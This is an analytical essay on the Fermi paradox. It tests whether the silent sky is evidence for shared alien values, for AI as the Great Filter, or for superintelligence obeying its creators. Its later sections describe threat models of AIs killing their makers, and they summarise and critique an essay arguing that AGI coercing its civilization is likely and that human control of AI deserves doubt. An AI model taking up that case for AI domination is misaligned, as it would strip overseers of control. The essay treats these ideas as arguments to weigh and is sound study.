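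He illustrates this with four equally skilled foragers, two who share food and two who don't. By luck, one of each kind comes home with plenty and the others find nothing. The lucky sharer easily feeds her partner because she has little use for the extra food. The lucky non-sharer lets his partner starve. Later the luck reverses. The sharer's partner feeds her in return, and the remaining non-sharer dies too. Luck matters a great deal to real hunters. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people hunting large game succeeded about once in 37 hunting days in the wet season.

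Sharing required little sacrifice because extra food brought diminishing returns. Under Vallstrom's strict definition, a benefit has diminishing returns if it grows more slowly than every root of the resources used, however high. The logarithm is the standard example. As societies get richer, he argues, extra resources are worth less to them and they give up less by cooperating, so they should become more cooperative. A very old and rich society would gain so little from another galaxy that it might have no incentive to colonize it.

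His evidence comes from humans. Well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, homicide rates have fallen over the past few centuries, and the number of births worldwide peaked in 2012. He also reports contrary findings. In dictator games, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split, people give away a smaller share when the sum is larger. In some experiments, people also become more willing to lie as the reward for lying grows.

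Even if the human trend is real, diminishing returns would prevent expansion only if a society had some other reason not to expand. If its welfare rises with the logarithm of its resources, more resources always add some welfare. Going from one star to 100 billion would add about 37 times as much as going from one star to two. That is a small gain for so many stars, but the society only has to build the first few probes itself.

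Vallstrom thinks cooperation would keep a civilization from expanding through space, since a cooperative society should want a good reason before doing anything with so large an impact. This might stop it from taking an inhabited planet. It is less clear why it would leave empty planetary systems alone, as they contain nobody to cooperate with. The foragers cooperate because they meet again, but a civilization 10,000 light-years away can't return a favour for at least 10,000 years.

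Diminishing returns also need not apply to whole societies. Doubling one person's resources may do little for that person, but the added resources could give a second person a good life. A society that values additional lives therefore gets roughly constant returns from additional stars. Vallstrom also rejects utilitarianism on other grounds, but to use the silence to show that old societies don't value additional lives, he must first assume that old societies exist.

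### Leaving for inner space

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilizations to leave ordinary space. According to *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), they pack their computing into ever smaller and denser forms until they end up in something like a black hole. Black holes might be ideal places to compute and collect energy. They also slow time for anyone nearby, so civilizations that set out millions of years apart might still meet and merge.

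Smart argues by analogy with embryos that every civilization will do this. Identical twins differ in many small ways but grow the same organs in the same order. If the universe also develops according to a plan, civilizations could differ in their details and still pass through the same stages. Smart also suggests that a one-way message or probe might make the civilizations that receive it more alike, leaving them with less to teach one another when they merged. Every advanced civilization might therefore come to forbid such messages on ethical grounds.

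Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, adds that networks of minds become more ethical and better at restraining themselves as they grow more complex. He concedes that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs."

The analogy is the weakest part of the hypothesis. Embryos develop reliably because, over billions of years, natural selection has removed genomes that failed to produce working bodies. For the universe to develop reliably for the same reason, universes would have to reproduce, pass on their traits and undergo selection. Smart says that several cosmologists believe universes reproduce, but nobody has observed this.

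A reader of Smart's essay objected that human beliefs depend mostly on the culture people grow up in. Smart answered that old people in every culture are more predictable than young ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that old people agree with each other, because two people with fixed habits can each be predictable from their own past and still disagree completely.

Smart describes civilizations that stay in ordinary space as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. If there were a million civilizations, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still leave 100 in ordinary space. He allows that young civilizations might produce some signals or subtle engineering, but any young civilization that launched self-copying probes before leaving could still transform the Galaxy.

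Universe Today describes a related argument by Ćirković, who thinks advanced civilizations would rather make the best use of their home system than build an empire. Better technology would let them do far more with the matter there, but also with the matter in every other planetary system, so efficiency alone doesn't make other systems less worth having.

The transcension hypothesis at least predicts that every civilization's radio leakage should stop as it turns inward. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the Galaxy, where civilizations would have had the most time to leave. Testing the second prediction would require a map of planets with life, and Earth is the only one we know of so far.

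*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (July 2026) also argues that we can't detect advanced aliens because they have already transcended, but it describes their transcension as "unconstrained". A silent sky is certain if this is true and equally certain if there are no aliens, so the silence can't favour either explanation. And if "unconstrained" means that no common process guides these civilizations, Smart's reason for expecting them all to do the same thing doesn't apply.

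### Agreement without moral facts

The convergent morality thesis is that a fair share of all possible minds, including human minds, would want roughly the same things after ideal reflection. This could be true even if objective values don't exist, because the logic of living together, or the pressures that shape evolved social minds, might lead reflective beings from different starting points to similar conclusions.

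The best evidence that advanced agents converge on shared values is how humans change their minds. When people revise their moral views after long thought, they can often give reasons that their earlier selves would have accepted. Most of us would also give more weight to the moral opinion of a careful person who has considered a question for years. It would be harder to explain why reflection helps if values were arbitrary.

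But humans share a biology and much of their history, so this agreement may not extend to aliens. Some of what looks like moral convergence between societies may also be convergence on useful rules rather than on values. A society that cares above all about paperclips and one that cares above all about staples might both forbid theft, because theft would slow production. They could agree on a whole legal code and still disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy.

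The thesis could also be true and explain very little about the sky, because a fair share of minds isn't nearly all of them.

Including humans in the group creates another difficulty. If other minds would end up wanting what we would want, our own ambitions are evidence about theirs. Many people hope that humanity will settle other stars. Reflection might change those ambitions, but if it doesn't, the convergent morality thesis predicts widespread interstellar settlement wherever civilizations are common.

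### Norms from a cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers agreement on a still larger scale. The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail across all of existence. Its members might be superintelligences, galaxy-sized civilizations, gods, or whoever is running a simulation that contains us. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be simulated. He doesn't rely on there being aliens in the observable universe, which he considers far from certain and arguably not even likely.

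Host members might be in open conflict, indifferent to one another, or fully united. Bostrom describes several ways they could come to share values. Sufficiently enlightened minds may converge. Societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves may drift towards the same arrangements. He adds that human societies' failure to converge so far is only weak evidence against this, because they don't yet have those technologies. Nearly all AIs that deviate from their makers' intentions may also do so in the same direction.

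Members that kept different values could still adopt common rules. They might negotiate if they ever met. Otherwise, each might predict what the others would do and adjust its own behaviour, expecting them to do the same.

None of this implies that we would see no alien civilizations. If every member of the host lived beyond the reach of our telescopes, our sky would look empty even if none of them held back. Bostrom allows that the rules might let each civilization use some of its resources for its own purposes, which could be highly visible. He also considers the possibility that AIs that went wrong would all share a goal requiring a lot of resources, in which case convergence would fill the sky with visible activity.

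He suggests that human values are fairly easy to satisfy, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. A civilization with such values might leave most of the universe to others. But it would still want one galaxy, and if it used all of that galaxy's starlight, the infrared searches would have a good chance of detecting it.

Host norms would keep a newcomer at home only if five conditions held. The host's members would have to reason in ways that others could predict, and coordinate even when a reply takes thousands of years. Their rules would have to forbid visible expansion. A civilization with its first starships would have to work out those rules without having heard from anyone, and care enough to obey them. If each condition were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about 33 percent.

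Bostrom expects superintelligences to be better than we are at discovering such norms. He expects them to comply when the reason is prudential, but says that when the reason is moral, compliance may depend on whether they have moral motives. Minds also predict each other least reliably when they have little in common, and agreement between such minds most needs explaining.

### Reasons to expect disagreement

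Orthogonality shows at most that advanced minds could have different values. To expect that they do, we need a process that produces the differences, and evolution is the obvious candidate. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects several writers' views on this, including Brian Tomasik's. He asks what would have happened if another animal had taken our place. Bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilization than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a less compassionate one. He suspects that most replacements would be less compassionate. One reason is that we ask about compassion only because humans happen to value it.

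Tomasik accepts that a species has to cooperate to reach the stars, but points out that it could do so under an authoritarian government or through fierce loyalty to its own group. This is a serious problem for Vallstrom's argument, because even if every advanced society has learned to cooperate, they could have done so in ways that leave them with very different attitudes to outsiders and to empty space.

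Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same collection, is less sure that values will differ. Impartial concern for others might be a by-product of cooperative instincts that evolution favours on many planets. It might instead come from a few human cultures, though common economic conditions could produce similar cultures elsewhere. He doubts that arguments on either side will be robust, because we have a sample of only one species.

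Technology could also increase the differences. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Geoffrey Miller argued that evolutionary principles allow reasonable guesses about the minds of naturally evolved aliens, but that aliens who engineer themselves and build AIs could depart dramatically from what those principles predict. Only these aliens are likely to fill a galaxy, so the principles may be least reliable for the cases most relevant here.

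Instrumental convergence gives another reason to expect lasting disagreement, since almost any agent has reason to keep its goals unchanged. An agent that protects its goals early, perhaps long before it has thought them through, will keep whatever goals it had at that moment. Reflection can bring agents' goals together only if they let it change those goals, so two such agents could reach the same conclusions about physics without their goals becoming any more similar.

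These arguments make near-universal agreement on final values unlikely, though partial agreement is quite plausible. Evolved social species might often share rules about promises or theft, for example. But if many civilizations exist, partial agreement would not explain why we see none of them.

### What the silence can distinguish

Let *s* be the chance of a silent sky if shared values don't stop any civilization from expanding visibly, whether the silence is because civilizations are rare or for some other reason. By the rule worked out earlier, the silence favours shared values that rule out visible expansion over shared values that demand it by a factor of 1/*s*.

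The support for convergence in general is weaker, because advanced minds might converge on either kind of value. Let *q* be the chance that shared values, if there are any, rule out visible expansion. The silence then favours convergence over divergence by

1 − q + q/s

The table gives both likelihood ratios for several values of *s*.

| Chance of silence without restraint (*s*) | Restrained against expansive shared values | Convergence against divergence, *q* = 1/4 | Convergence against divergence, *q* = 1/10 |
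|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 26 | 11 |

The silence is therefore much better evidence about which values advanced minds would share than about whether they share any. Someone who starts with a 40 percent belief in convergence, thinks that one in four sets of shared values would be restrained, and puts *s* at 0.2 should raise their belief in convergence to 57 percent after taking the silence into account. Their probability that the shared values are restrained, if advanced minds do converge, should rise much more, from 25 to 62.5 percent.

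The two likelihood ratios are equal only if *q* is 1, meaning we are certain in advance that minds with shared values would choose not to expand into space.

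## Testing the claim that superintelligence follows its creators

Shared values keep a civilization at home only if its machines act on them, and machines that escape control may have other goals. Some writers think disobedient or uncontrollable AI destroys nearly every civilization that builds it, which would explain why we see no alien civilizations.

### AI as the Great Filter

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) argues by elimination that AI could be the Great Filter. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, so natural disasters are poor candidates. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond to it. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and we have survived them so far. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that nobody fully understands, above all AI. Bailey compares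 a superintelligence to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that the Neanderthals disappeared after they met modern humans.

The weak point in Bailey's argument is how he rules out the early steps as the filter. He doubts that life rarely begins, partly because he thinks we should assume that Earth is a typical rocky planet. But every observer lives on a planet where life began, however few such planets there are, so our existence doesn't show that life is typical of rocky planets. The estimate for natural disasters doesn't rule out the early steps either, because it measures how safe humans are now that they exist, and the filter could lie billions of years earlier.

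Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, relies on timing instead. AI improves faster than a civilization can settle other planets, because AI progress is mostly a matter of computation, while settlement takes energy, materials and ways to keep people alive. Garrett expects this to be true of every civilization, so that disaster comes while everyone still lives on one planet and a civilization is detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, a new civilization appears in the Galaxy about once a century, so only one or two would exist at any time and radio searches would probably miss them.

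This accounts for the lack of radio signals, but that needed little explanation. The chance that some civilization has expanded visibly depends on how many have ever existed, and one per century over ten billion years makes 100 million. For at least an even chance that we would see no expansion, each civilization's chance of leaving behind anything that spread visibly through the Galaxy could be no more than about one in 144 million. Garrett notes that a civilization of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration". Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the difficulty that machines that outlive their makers should be visible themselves.

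### Why a hostile AI should be visible

Hanson had already made this objection when he warned that some disaster may lie ahead of humanity, adding that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Katja Grace explained the reasoning in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI built on Earth escaped control and reshaped much of the universe, our star would have passed the entire Great Filter. This holds whether or not the thing that expands is alive or obeys anyone.

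The objection is especially awkward for Bailey, who uses instrumental convergence to argue that an AI would compete with its makers for resources. An AI that kills its makers for their resources also has a reason to want the resources of other stars. Bailey imagines the "competitive AI offspring" of an alien species moving through the cosmos and killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Those machines would have passed the filter, and they could explain the silence only if they policed everyone else while staying hard to see. He also thinks finding an alien AI with no sign of its biological makers would support the theory. Such a discovery would show that AI kills civilizations, but if the AI had spread from its home star, it would also show that killing its makers doesn't stop expansion.

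Garrett partly answers this with a scenario in which armies give AI control of their weapons before anyone builds a superintelligence. The resulting nuclear war destroys both the civilization and its machines, leaving nothing to expand. But the war would have to come before superintelligence on nearly every one of 100 million planets. A reader of the 2014 essay *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* objected to explanations of this kind, arguing that different civilizations would develop technologies in different orders. Some would build a superintelligence before they had the weapons for such a war.

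According to the essay, an AI could easily colonize the universe, so whatever prevents colonization (the filter) must act before anyone builds one. Either such an AI is easy to build, in which case we might be about to build one and the filter must be behind us, or it is hard to build. AI has become far more capable since 2014, which makes it less likely that such an AI is hard to build and more likely that the filter is behind us.

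### AIs too fast to see

A hostile AI might also expand so quickly that nobody sees it coming. At 99.9 percent of the speed of light, a probe from the far side of the Galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its launch. A commenter on Gregory Lewis's *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) argued that almost every young civilization would then see an empty sky, even if such AIs were common. ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI.)

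Another commenter replied that if very fast AIs were common, they would have occupied most of the available planets long ago. Nearly all the civilizations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. Our late arrival is therefore evidence against common, very fast AIs. The strength of that evidence depends on how late we are, and the grabby aliens model holds that humans are early.

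*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) accepts that a hostile AI can't ordinarily be the filter, but supposes that a superintelligence finds a way to travel faster than light. The first one anywhere could then fill the universe before a second civilization had time to develop. Anyone who wondered about the silence would belong to the first civilization and see no others. The essay acknowledges that the universe may be too large for even exponential growth to fill, and that faster-than-light travel may be impossible. Nothing in known physics gives us a reason to expect that such travel is possible.

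### Late filters and hostile AIs

Lewis went beyond the conclusion that AI can't be the main filter. He argued that the common belief that the Great Filter lies ahead of humanity is in tension with another common belief, that an expanding hostile AI is the greatest danger we face. If the filter is ahead, many civilizations have reached our stage, but almost none can have produced such an AI, because we would see it. Anyone who thinks that civilizations like ours often produce one should conclude that few civilizations ever get this far.

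A small example shows how strong the conflict is. Suppose again that civilizations are rare with probability 0.7, and that there are a thousand others with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the risk of a civilization at our stage producing an expanding hostile AI is equally likely to be one in ten or practically zero. Finally, suppose that if civilizations are common and such AIs practically never arise, there is a 20 percent chance that something else keeps the sky silent.

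| Combination | Before | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations rare, hostile AI a one in ten risk | 35% | 48% |
| Civilizations rare, hostile AI practically never | 35% | 48% |
| Civilizations common, hostile AI a one in ten risk | 15% | 0% |
| Civilizations common, hostile AI practically never | 15% | 4% |

The silence rules out the third combination, as Lewis says. But the probability that hostile AI is a serious risk falls only from 50 to 48 percent, because if civilizations are rare, nobody else has run that risk. If the probability of rarity had started at 1 percent, the probability that hostile AI is a serious risk would have fallen to 5 percent. Lewis called the silence "substantial evidence" for attributing less of humanity's danger to AI, but that is right only for someone who already thinks civilizations are probably common.

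His essay allows for this. In the version on his own website, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), he still grants that a planet might have a one in a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) chance of producing intelligent life, which would then have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. AI would kill nine civilizations out of ten but account for just one power of ten in a filter that may need twenty or more.

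*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses Lewis's kind of reasoning without his caveat. It argues that unless humanity is unique, something must stop civilizations like ours before they grow by another factor of 100,000 to ten million. An AI with an unlimited appetite for resources can't be that obstacle, so the essay treats such AIs as less of a worry than an unknown obstacle ahead. Bailey also assumes that Earth is typical, but concludes that AI probably is the obstacle. If Earth is typical in the sense both arguments need, the essay's argument is stronger than Bailey's, at least about AIs that expand. But both conclusions depend mostly on that assumption, and neither source gives a good reason to think that planets with civilizations are common.

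The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes Lewis's conflict much stronger. It favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, and a world in which we are about to build an expanding AI can contain hardly any others. In the example above, SIA would cut the probability that hostile AI is a serious risk from 50 percent to about 1 percent. This is why Grace says that AI is no big threat. In a related argument, she says that SIA puts the filter ahead of us. She notes that, for the same reason, SIA also makes an obedient AI that settled space peacefully less likely.

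Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Grace finds that what we should expect about AI depends on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, an expanding AI would create so many later observers that we would be unusually early, so we shouldn't expect one. If it includes only beings like us, an AI that ended human history soon would make our place in that history more typical, so we should expect one.

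Her title claims more than her argument supports. SIA counts only against AIs that reshape the universe. It raises the probability of an AI that kills its makers and does nothing else, as it does for any other explanation in which civilizations are common but quiet.

### AIs that kill and then stop

A hostile AI that did not try to expand could destroy a civilization without leaving anything for us to see. Commenters on Lewis's essay gave the example of an AI ordered to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate everyone's pleasure centres, find a way to blow up the Sun, and then shut itself down because its task would be complete.

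Another commenter answered that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would try to make sure nothing had gone wrong. The Sun might somehow survive, or passing aliens might restore it. If probes took little effort to build, the AI would send some out to gather resources and guard against this, so even a goal that seems to end on Earth could lead it to expand. The reply applies only to an AI that keeps trying to improve its odds, not to one that breaks down or stops when it judges the task done.

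*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016) proposed AI as an explanation for the absence of visible alien civilizations. In the discussion that followed, a commenter called turchin agreed that AIs might halt for many reasons, but thought that some would first have launched simple self-copying probes. These probes couldn't change their goals, so they would keep spreading after the AI that built them had halted.

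AIs that stop could explain the silence of many civilizations only if almost none of them launched anything before stopping, because of the uniformity requirement. But the silence gives us no reassurance about these AIs, because we would also see an empty sky if hostile AIs killed their makers and stayed at home.

### Whether silence favours obedient machines

If an AI that escaped control would normally expand, the absence of visible alien civilizations might seem to be evidence that AIs usually obey their creators. Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have debated a version of this idea. In that version, a hostile AI can take whatever it wants, while a friendly one has to look after its makers and perhaps spare inhabited planets, so the hostile AI should spread further and be easier to see. Seeing none would then imply that either civilizations are very rare or the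 AIs they build usually turn out friendly.

The main reply was that an AI's concern for its makers would hardly slow its expansion. Most planets are lifeless, and there are no inhabited planets to avoid between galaxies. An obedient AI would also have a reason to expand quickly, to reach distant resources before a hostile AI could. Even if this concern slowed it from 99.9999 to 99.999 percent of the speed of light, observers on Earth could not tell the difference.

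One participant suggested a better reason to think an obedient AI would be somewhat less likely to expand than one whose goal arose from a programming mistake. Evolution may produce beings who value restraint or respect for others' territory, and an AI that obeyed them would inherit those values. An accidental goal would be much less likely to include them. But if nearly all AIs of both kinds expand, obedience still does little to explain why we see no alien civilizations.

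The debate also confused obedience with kindness. An AI that perfectly obeyed its alien makers would be friendly to them but might not care about us. If they wanted the Solar System, the AI would take it for them. Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that alien machines obey their makers. If a kind AI were nearby, we would also have to explain why it hasn't helped us.

The absence of visible alien civilizations is only weak evidence that superintelligence obeys its creators. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that no other civilization arose near enough to notice and a 30 percent chance that exactly one did. Suppose also that an obedient AI would expand visibly with probability 0.9, because a few creators would prefer not to expand, and that a disobedient one would do so with probability 0.99. The chance of seeing no other civilization is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 if AIs obey and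 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.703, or about 1.04, so someone who began with even odds would end up 50.9 percent sure that superintelligence obeys its creators.

More civilizations would not generally make the evidence stronger. The next table varies their number and the probability that there are none, assuming each AI behaves independently of the others.

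| Other civilizations, if there are any | Ratio for obedience, none with probability 0.7 | Ratio for obedience, none with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.004 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If ten civilizations had arisen nearby, we would almost certainly see signs of at least one, whether or not their AIs obeyed them. The silence would be useful evidence about obedience only if we were nearly sure that at least one other civilization had arisen nearby and thought that no more than a few had.

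Using SIA doesn't change this much. Under Olson and Ord's rule, we divide the starting probability of each hypothesis by its expanding share, which favours obedience by a factor of 0.99/0.9, or 1.1.

The calculation also depends on the guess that obedient AIs are less likely to expand than disobedient ones. If most creators were ambitious and many disobedient AIs broke down, obedient AIs would be more likely to expand, and the silence would be slight evidence that AIs disobey their creators.

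### The argument for domination

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* (2026) argues that the silence strongly favours AIs that override their makers. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Either humanity is the first civilization, or something universal stops civilizations like ours from visibly changing space.
2. Large projects in space require enormous amounts of computation for design, robotics and planning.
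3. A civilization with that much computing power will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do the full range of human intellectual work) before it expands, because AGI pays off sooner.
4. Humans would not keep their ambitions small for long by their own choice, and other species are probably similar.
5. The best candidate for the universal cause is therefore an AGI powerful enough to impose a limit on its whole civilization.

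The essay describes three ways an AGI could impose such a limit. It could kill its makers, but it would then have to choose to remain small itself, which fits only a narrow set of motives. It could persuade them, but everyone would have to stay persuaded indefinitely. Coercion is the most likely of the three, according to the essay. The civilization would survive, but the AGI would prevent anyone from expanding.

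If this is right, obedient superintelligence makes the absence of visible alien civilizations harder to explain, because obedient systems would carry out their makers' many different ambitions, and some of those would involve expanding into space. The essay concludes that researchers should doubt plans for AI that leaves people in charge, and should work on making eventual control by AI humane.

The first premise is the weakest. The essay admits that humanity might be first but treats this as a narrow possibility, because no current argument is strong enough to make it the default. The possibility matters even if it isn't the default. Sandberg and colleagues gave a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, and although that figure is uncertain, the essay offers no better estimate. The sky could also look empty even if humanity isn't first, under the grabby aliens model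 that Aaronson describes in *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

The steps about computing are more plausible. Even the self-copying probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan need an AI to run them, so a civilization would probably have advanced AI before it had a large presence in space, though the AI wouldn't necessarily rule the civilization.

A commenter objected that we see no civilizations of machines either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. The reply was that if AIs don't dominate, explaining the silence means explaining why both the makers and the machines hold back. A single ruling AI with stable preferences would explain the restraint of everyone under it.

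Within a single civilization, Hanson's point that a few determined individuals are enough to start expanding has much less force if a superintelligence can stop them. But that ability doesn't explain why the AIs ruling a thousand planets would all want to prevent expansion. Even if each AI independently had a 99 percent chance of preferring a small presence in space, some would almost certainly expand. The essay supposes that AGIs might converge on treating expansion as dangerous or immoral. This is the same claim of convergence on restraint, made about machines instead of their makers, and it needs its own argument.

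Suppose there is a probability *c* that ruling AIs share such a preference, and a probability *r* that civilizations are rare. Grant the essay that if civilizations are common, obedient AIs would never leave the sky silent, and assume that ruling AIs would do so only if they shared the preference. The silence then favours domination over obedience by

1 + c(1 − r)/r

With *c* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.7, this is about 1.04, the same size as the earlier ratio but in the opposite direction. With *r* at 0.38, it is 1.16. It reaches about 11 only if *r* is as low as 0.01. For someone who isn't already confident that civilizations are common, this is far too little evidence to redirect research on AI safety.

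A superintelligence could dominate a civilization while still obeying its creators. For example, a government that wanted to keep its people on one planet could order a superintelligence to stop them from leaving. From a distance, that civilization would look the same as one whose AI had seized control, so we couldn't tell from the silence which had happened.

Experiments on present AI models test much more directly whether the values developers try to give a system carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Anthropic's Claude models on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits, while training on a much smaller set of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas improved both. These models are not superintelligent, but researchers can change the training and repeat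 the experiment. That makes such experiments better evidence about obedience than a likelihood ratio of 1.04 based on seeing no alien civilizations, since there may have been none to see.

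## Checking for silence that needs no shared values

An AI that kept its makers at home would silence only one civilization, but a power that could do the same to its neighbours might silence a whole galaxy. That galaxy would look the same as one in which every civilization had converged on restraint, so silence alone can't show that they share values.

This check comes last because it matters only if there is uniform behaviour to explain. If civilizations are rare, nobody has to enforce silence. If they are common, shared values are only one of the causes that could hold all of them back. The table lists the best-known candidates.

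| Explanation | What it assumes about values | Who has to comply | What we might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo by agreement | Everyone accepts one rule about planets like ours | Every civilization and every faction within it | Waste heat, debris or a message from a dissenter |
| Policing by an old civilization | One civilization wants the sky kept quiet | Everyone else, by force | Old machines in or near the Solar System |
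| Dark forest | Nearly everyone puts survival first and distrusts strangers | Every survivor hides | Attacks on whoever gets noticed |
| Berserkers | One builder wants rivals dead, or makes a mistake | Nobody, because the victims have no say | Killing machines near most stars |
| Aestivation | Most goals benefit from computing, and their owners are patient | Whoever holds territory, with guards to stop the rest | Signs that somebody is saving matter for later |

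### A zoo by agreement

In 1973, John Ball, a scientist at MIT's Haystack Observatory, proposed that intelligent aliens might be almost everywhere and had "set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo" (abstract quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Life Elsewhere?*, 2024). Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, concluded that such civilizations are either extremely rare in the Galaxy or deliberately hiding from us.

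Crawford and Schulze-Makuch defend the zoo hypothesis mainly because they think the other explanations are even worse. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes their doubts at length. Civilizations that evolved independently would all have to accept the same rules. Since nobody seems to have interfered with life on Earth, those rules may have had to hold for billions of years. A treaty among our present neighbours wouldn't be enough, because stars circle the Galaxy at different rates and the civilization nearest to us keeps changing.

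The astronomer Amri Wandel has suggested that if aliens care only about technological societies, they need to have hidden from us for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred. That helps explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why nobody settled the Solar System during the billions of years when it had only microbes.

Even a successful treaty would be poor evidence of shared values. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, though they agreed on little else. Civilizations with opposed final values could likewise accept a rule against touching inhabited planets because each stood to gain from it.

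### Whether the first civilization could set the rule

Ronald Bracewell suggested that the Galaxy's first civilization might impose its rules on every later one, which would require a long head start. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, simulated the gaps between the arrivals of early civilizations and found that the first could have had the Galaxy to itself for immense periods. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, gives Hair's figure as up to 300 million years.

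Forgan objected that time alone doesn't settle the matter, because influence can't travel faster than light. He measured whether one civilization could reach the next with

H = c²(Δt)² − d²

where Δt is the time between their arrivals and d is the distance between them. If H is negative, the second civilization develops its own customs before it can hear from the first. Two civilizations 30,000 light-years apart, for example, need a gap of at least 30,000 years.

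Forgan then followed the chain from each civilization to the next. In a simple model with up to 10,000 civilizations scattered around a ring of the Galaxy, H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. In a more realistic simulation of stars and planets, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs, even when civilizations were rare.

A later model, from *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016), sorts civilizations into groups that share an early influence. With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if the average civilization lasted more than about 250,000 years. Forgan concludes that a galaxy-wide club requires civilizations to last well over a million years and to arise close together in time. He doubts that anything would synchronize their arrivals. Gamma-ray bursts could reset evolution on many planets at once, but only within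 roughly 10,000 light-years.

These results are strong evidence against a tradition that each civilization hands on to the next, but weaker evidence against a single lasting power. No two civilizations in the later model are more than about 65,000 light-years apart, so a signal from the first would reach every site within 65,000 years, and a probe at 1 percent of light speed would do so within 6.5 million. Hair's longest head start is more than forty times the probe's travel time. Forgan says that one ancient, long-lived civilization still wouldn't unite the Galaxy, but he tested this by making lifetimes vary more widely. This assigns long lifetimes at random, so the first civilization may not have one.

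Forgan also thinks that if the Galaxy has a single culture on this subject, somebody probably imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of the others. In that case, the zoo would reflect the values of whoever imposed it, and not necessarily those of the other civilizations.

### One set of values, enforced everywhere

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an enforcer could work. An early civilization sends probes to every star with instructions to stop anyone else from building probes. One decision-maker could write those instructions and make them unchangeable, so no other civilization has to share its values. The instructions would have few chances to change through copying, because only two or three generations of copies would separate home from nearly every star.

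They also suggest motives. A government might want to stop its dissidents from escaping, and the surest way is to reach every destination first. Civilizations could also be happy to leave the universe empty but afraid that someone else won't. Each knows that the others are reasoning the same way, so each has reason to take everything first and leave it unused. Fear could therefore cause enormous expansion without any visible sign of it.

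Such a project would be hard to notice, because a power that wanted to stay hidden could run its launches from small solar collectors in perhaps a dozen planetary systems. The probes could also last a long time. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) cites a proof that a system which slowly adds backup copies has some chance of surviving forever.

A civilization with a lead of some millions of years could keep the Milky Way looking natural without faster-than-light travel. Hanson thought that preserving a natural-looking universe would require such travel, and his objection is stronger between galaxies. At half the speed of light, police need 200 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light-years away, and anyone who starts expanding there in the meantime may be as powerful as the police by the time they arrive.

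The explanation then requires uniformity again, this time among empires instead of civilizations. Suppose 20 old powers divide up the part of the universe where we would notice expansion, and each independently has an even chance of keeping its territory quiet. The chance that all of them do is about one in a million. Policing explains the silence well only if one power, or very few, got everywhere first.

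An enforcer also has to tell others to keep out, and they may fight back. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) passes on this objection from a correspondent, who expected "a lot of shooting" if the intruders already held many planetary systems. A power with probes in place before anyone else evolved would avoid most of that. It would still need an unusual motive to control a galaxy and then make almost no use of it, but only one civilization has to have that motive. Bostrom's cosmic host might impose its norms in this way. The people running a simulation would be an extreme case, since they could decide what we see.

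### Fear and destruction

The dark forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, supposes that civilizations put survival first, can't be sure of a stranger's intentions, and know that a weak neighbour may become dangerous after a few centuries of technical progress. Each therefore destroys any other it notices, and the survivors keep quiet. The shared drive to survive is an example of instrumental convergence, because survival is useful for almost any final goal, so the hidden civilizations could disagree about everything else.

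The main objection is that fear is a better reason to spread than to hide. A single attack can destroy a civilization on one planet, while a civilization with a million settlements is much safer. In Armstrong and Sandberg's argument about taking the universe first, the same distrust leads a civilization to send probes everywhere. Attacking is also risky, because a third civilization may see where the attack came from.

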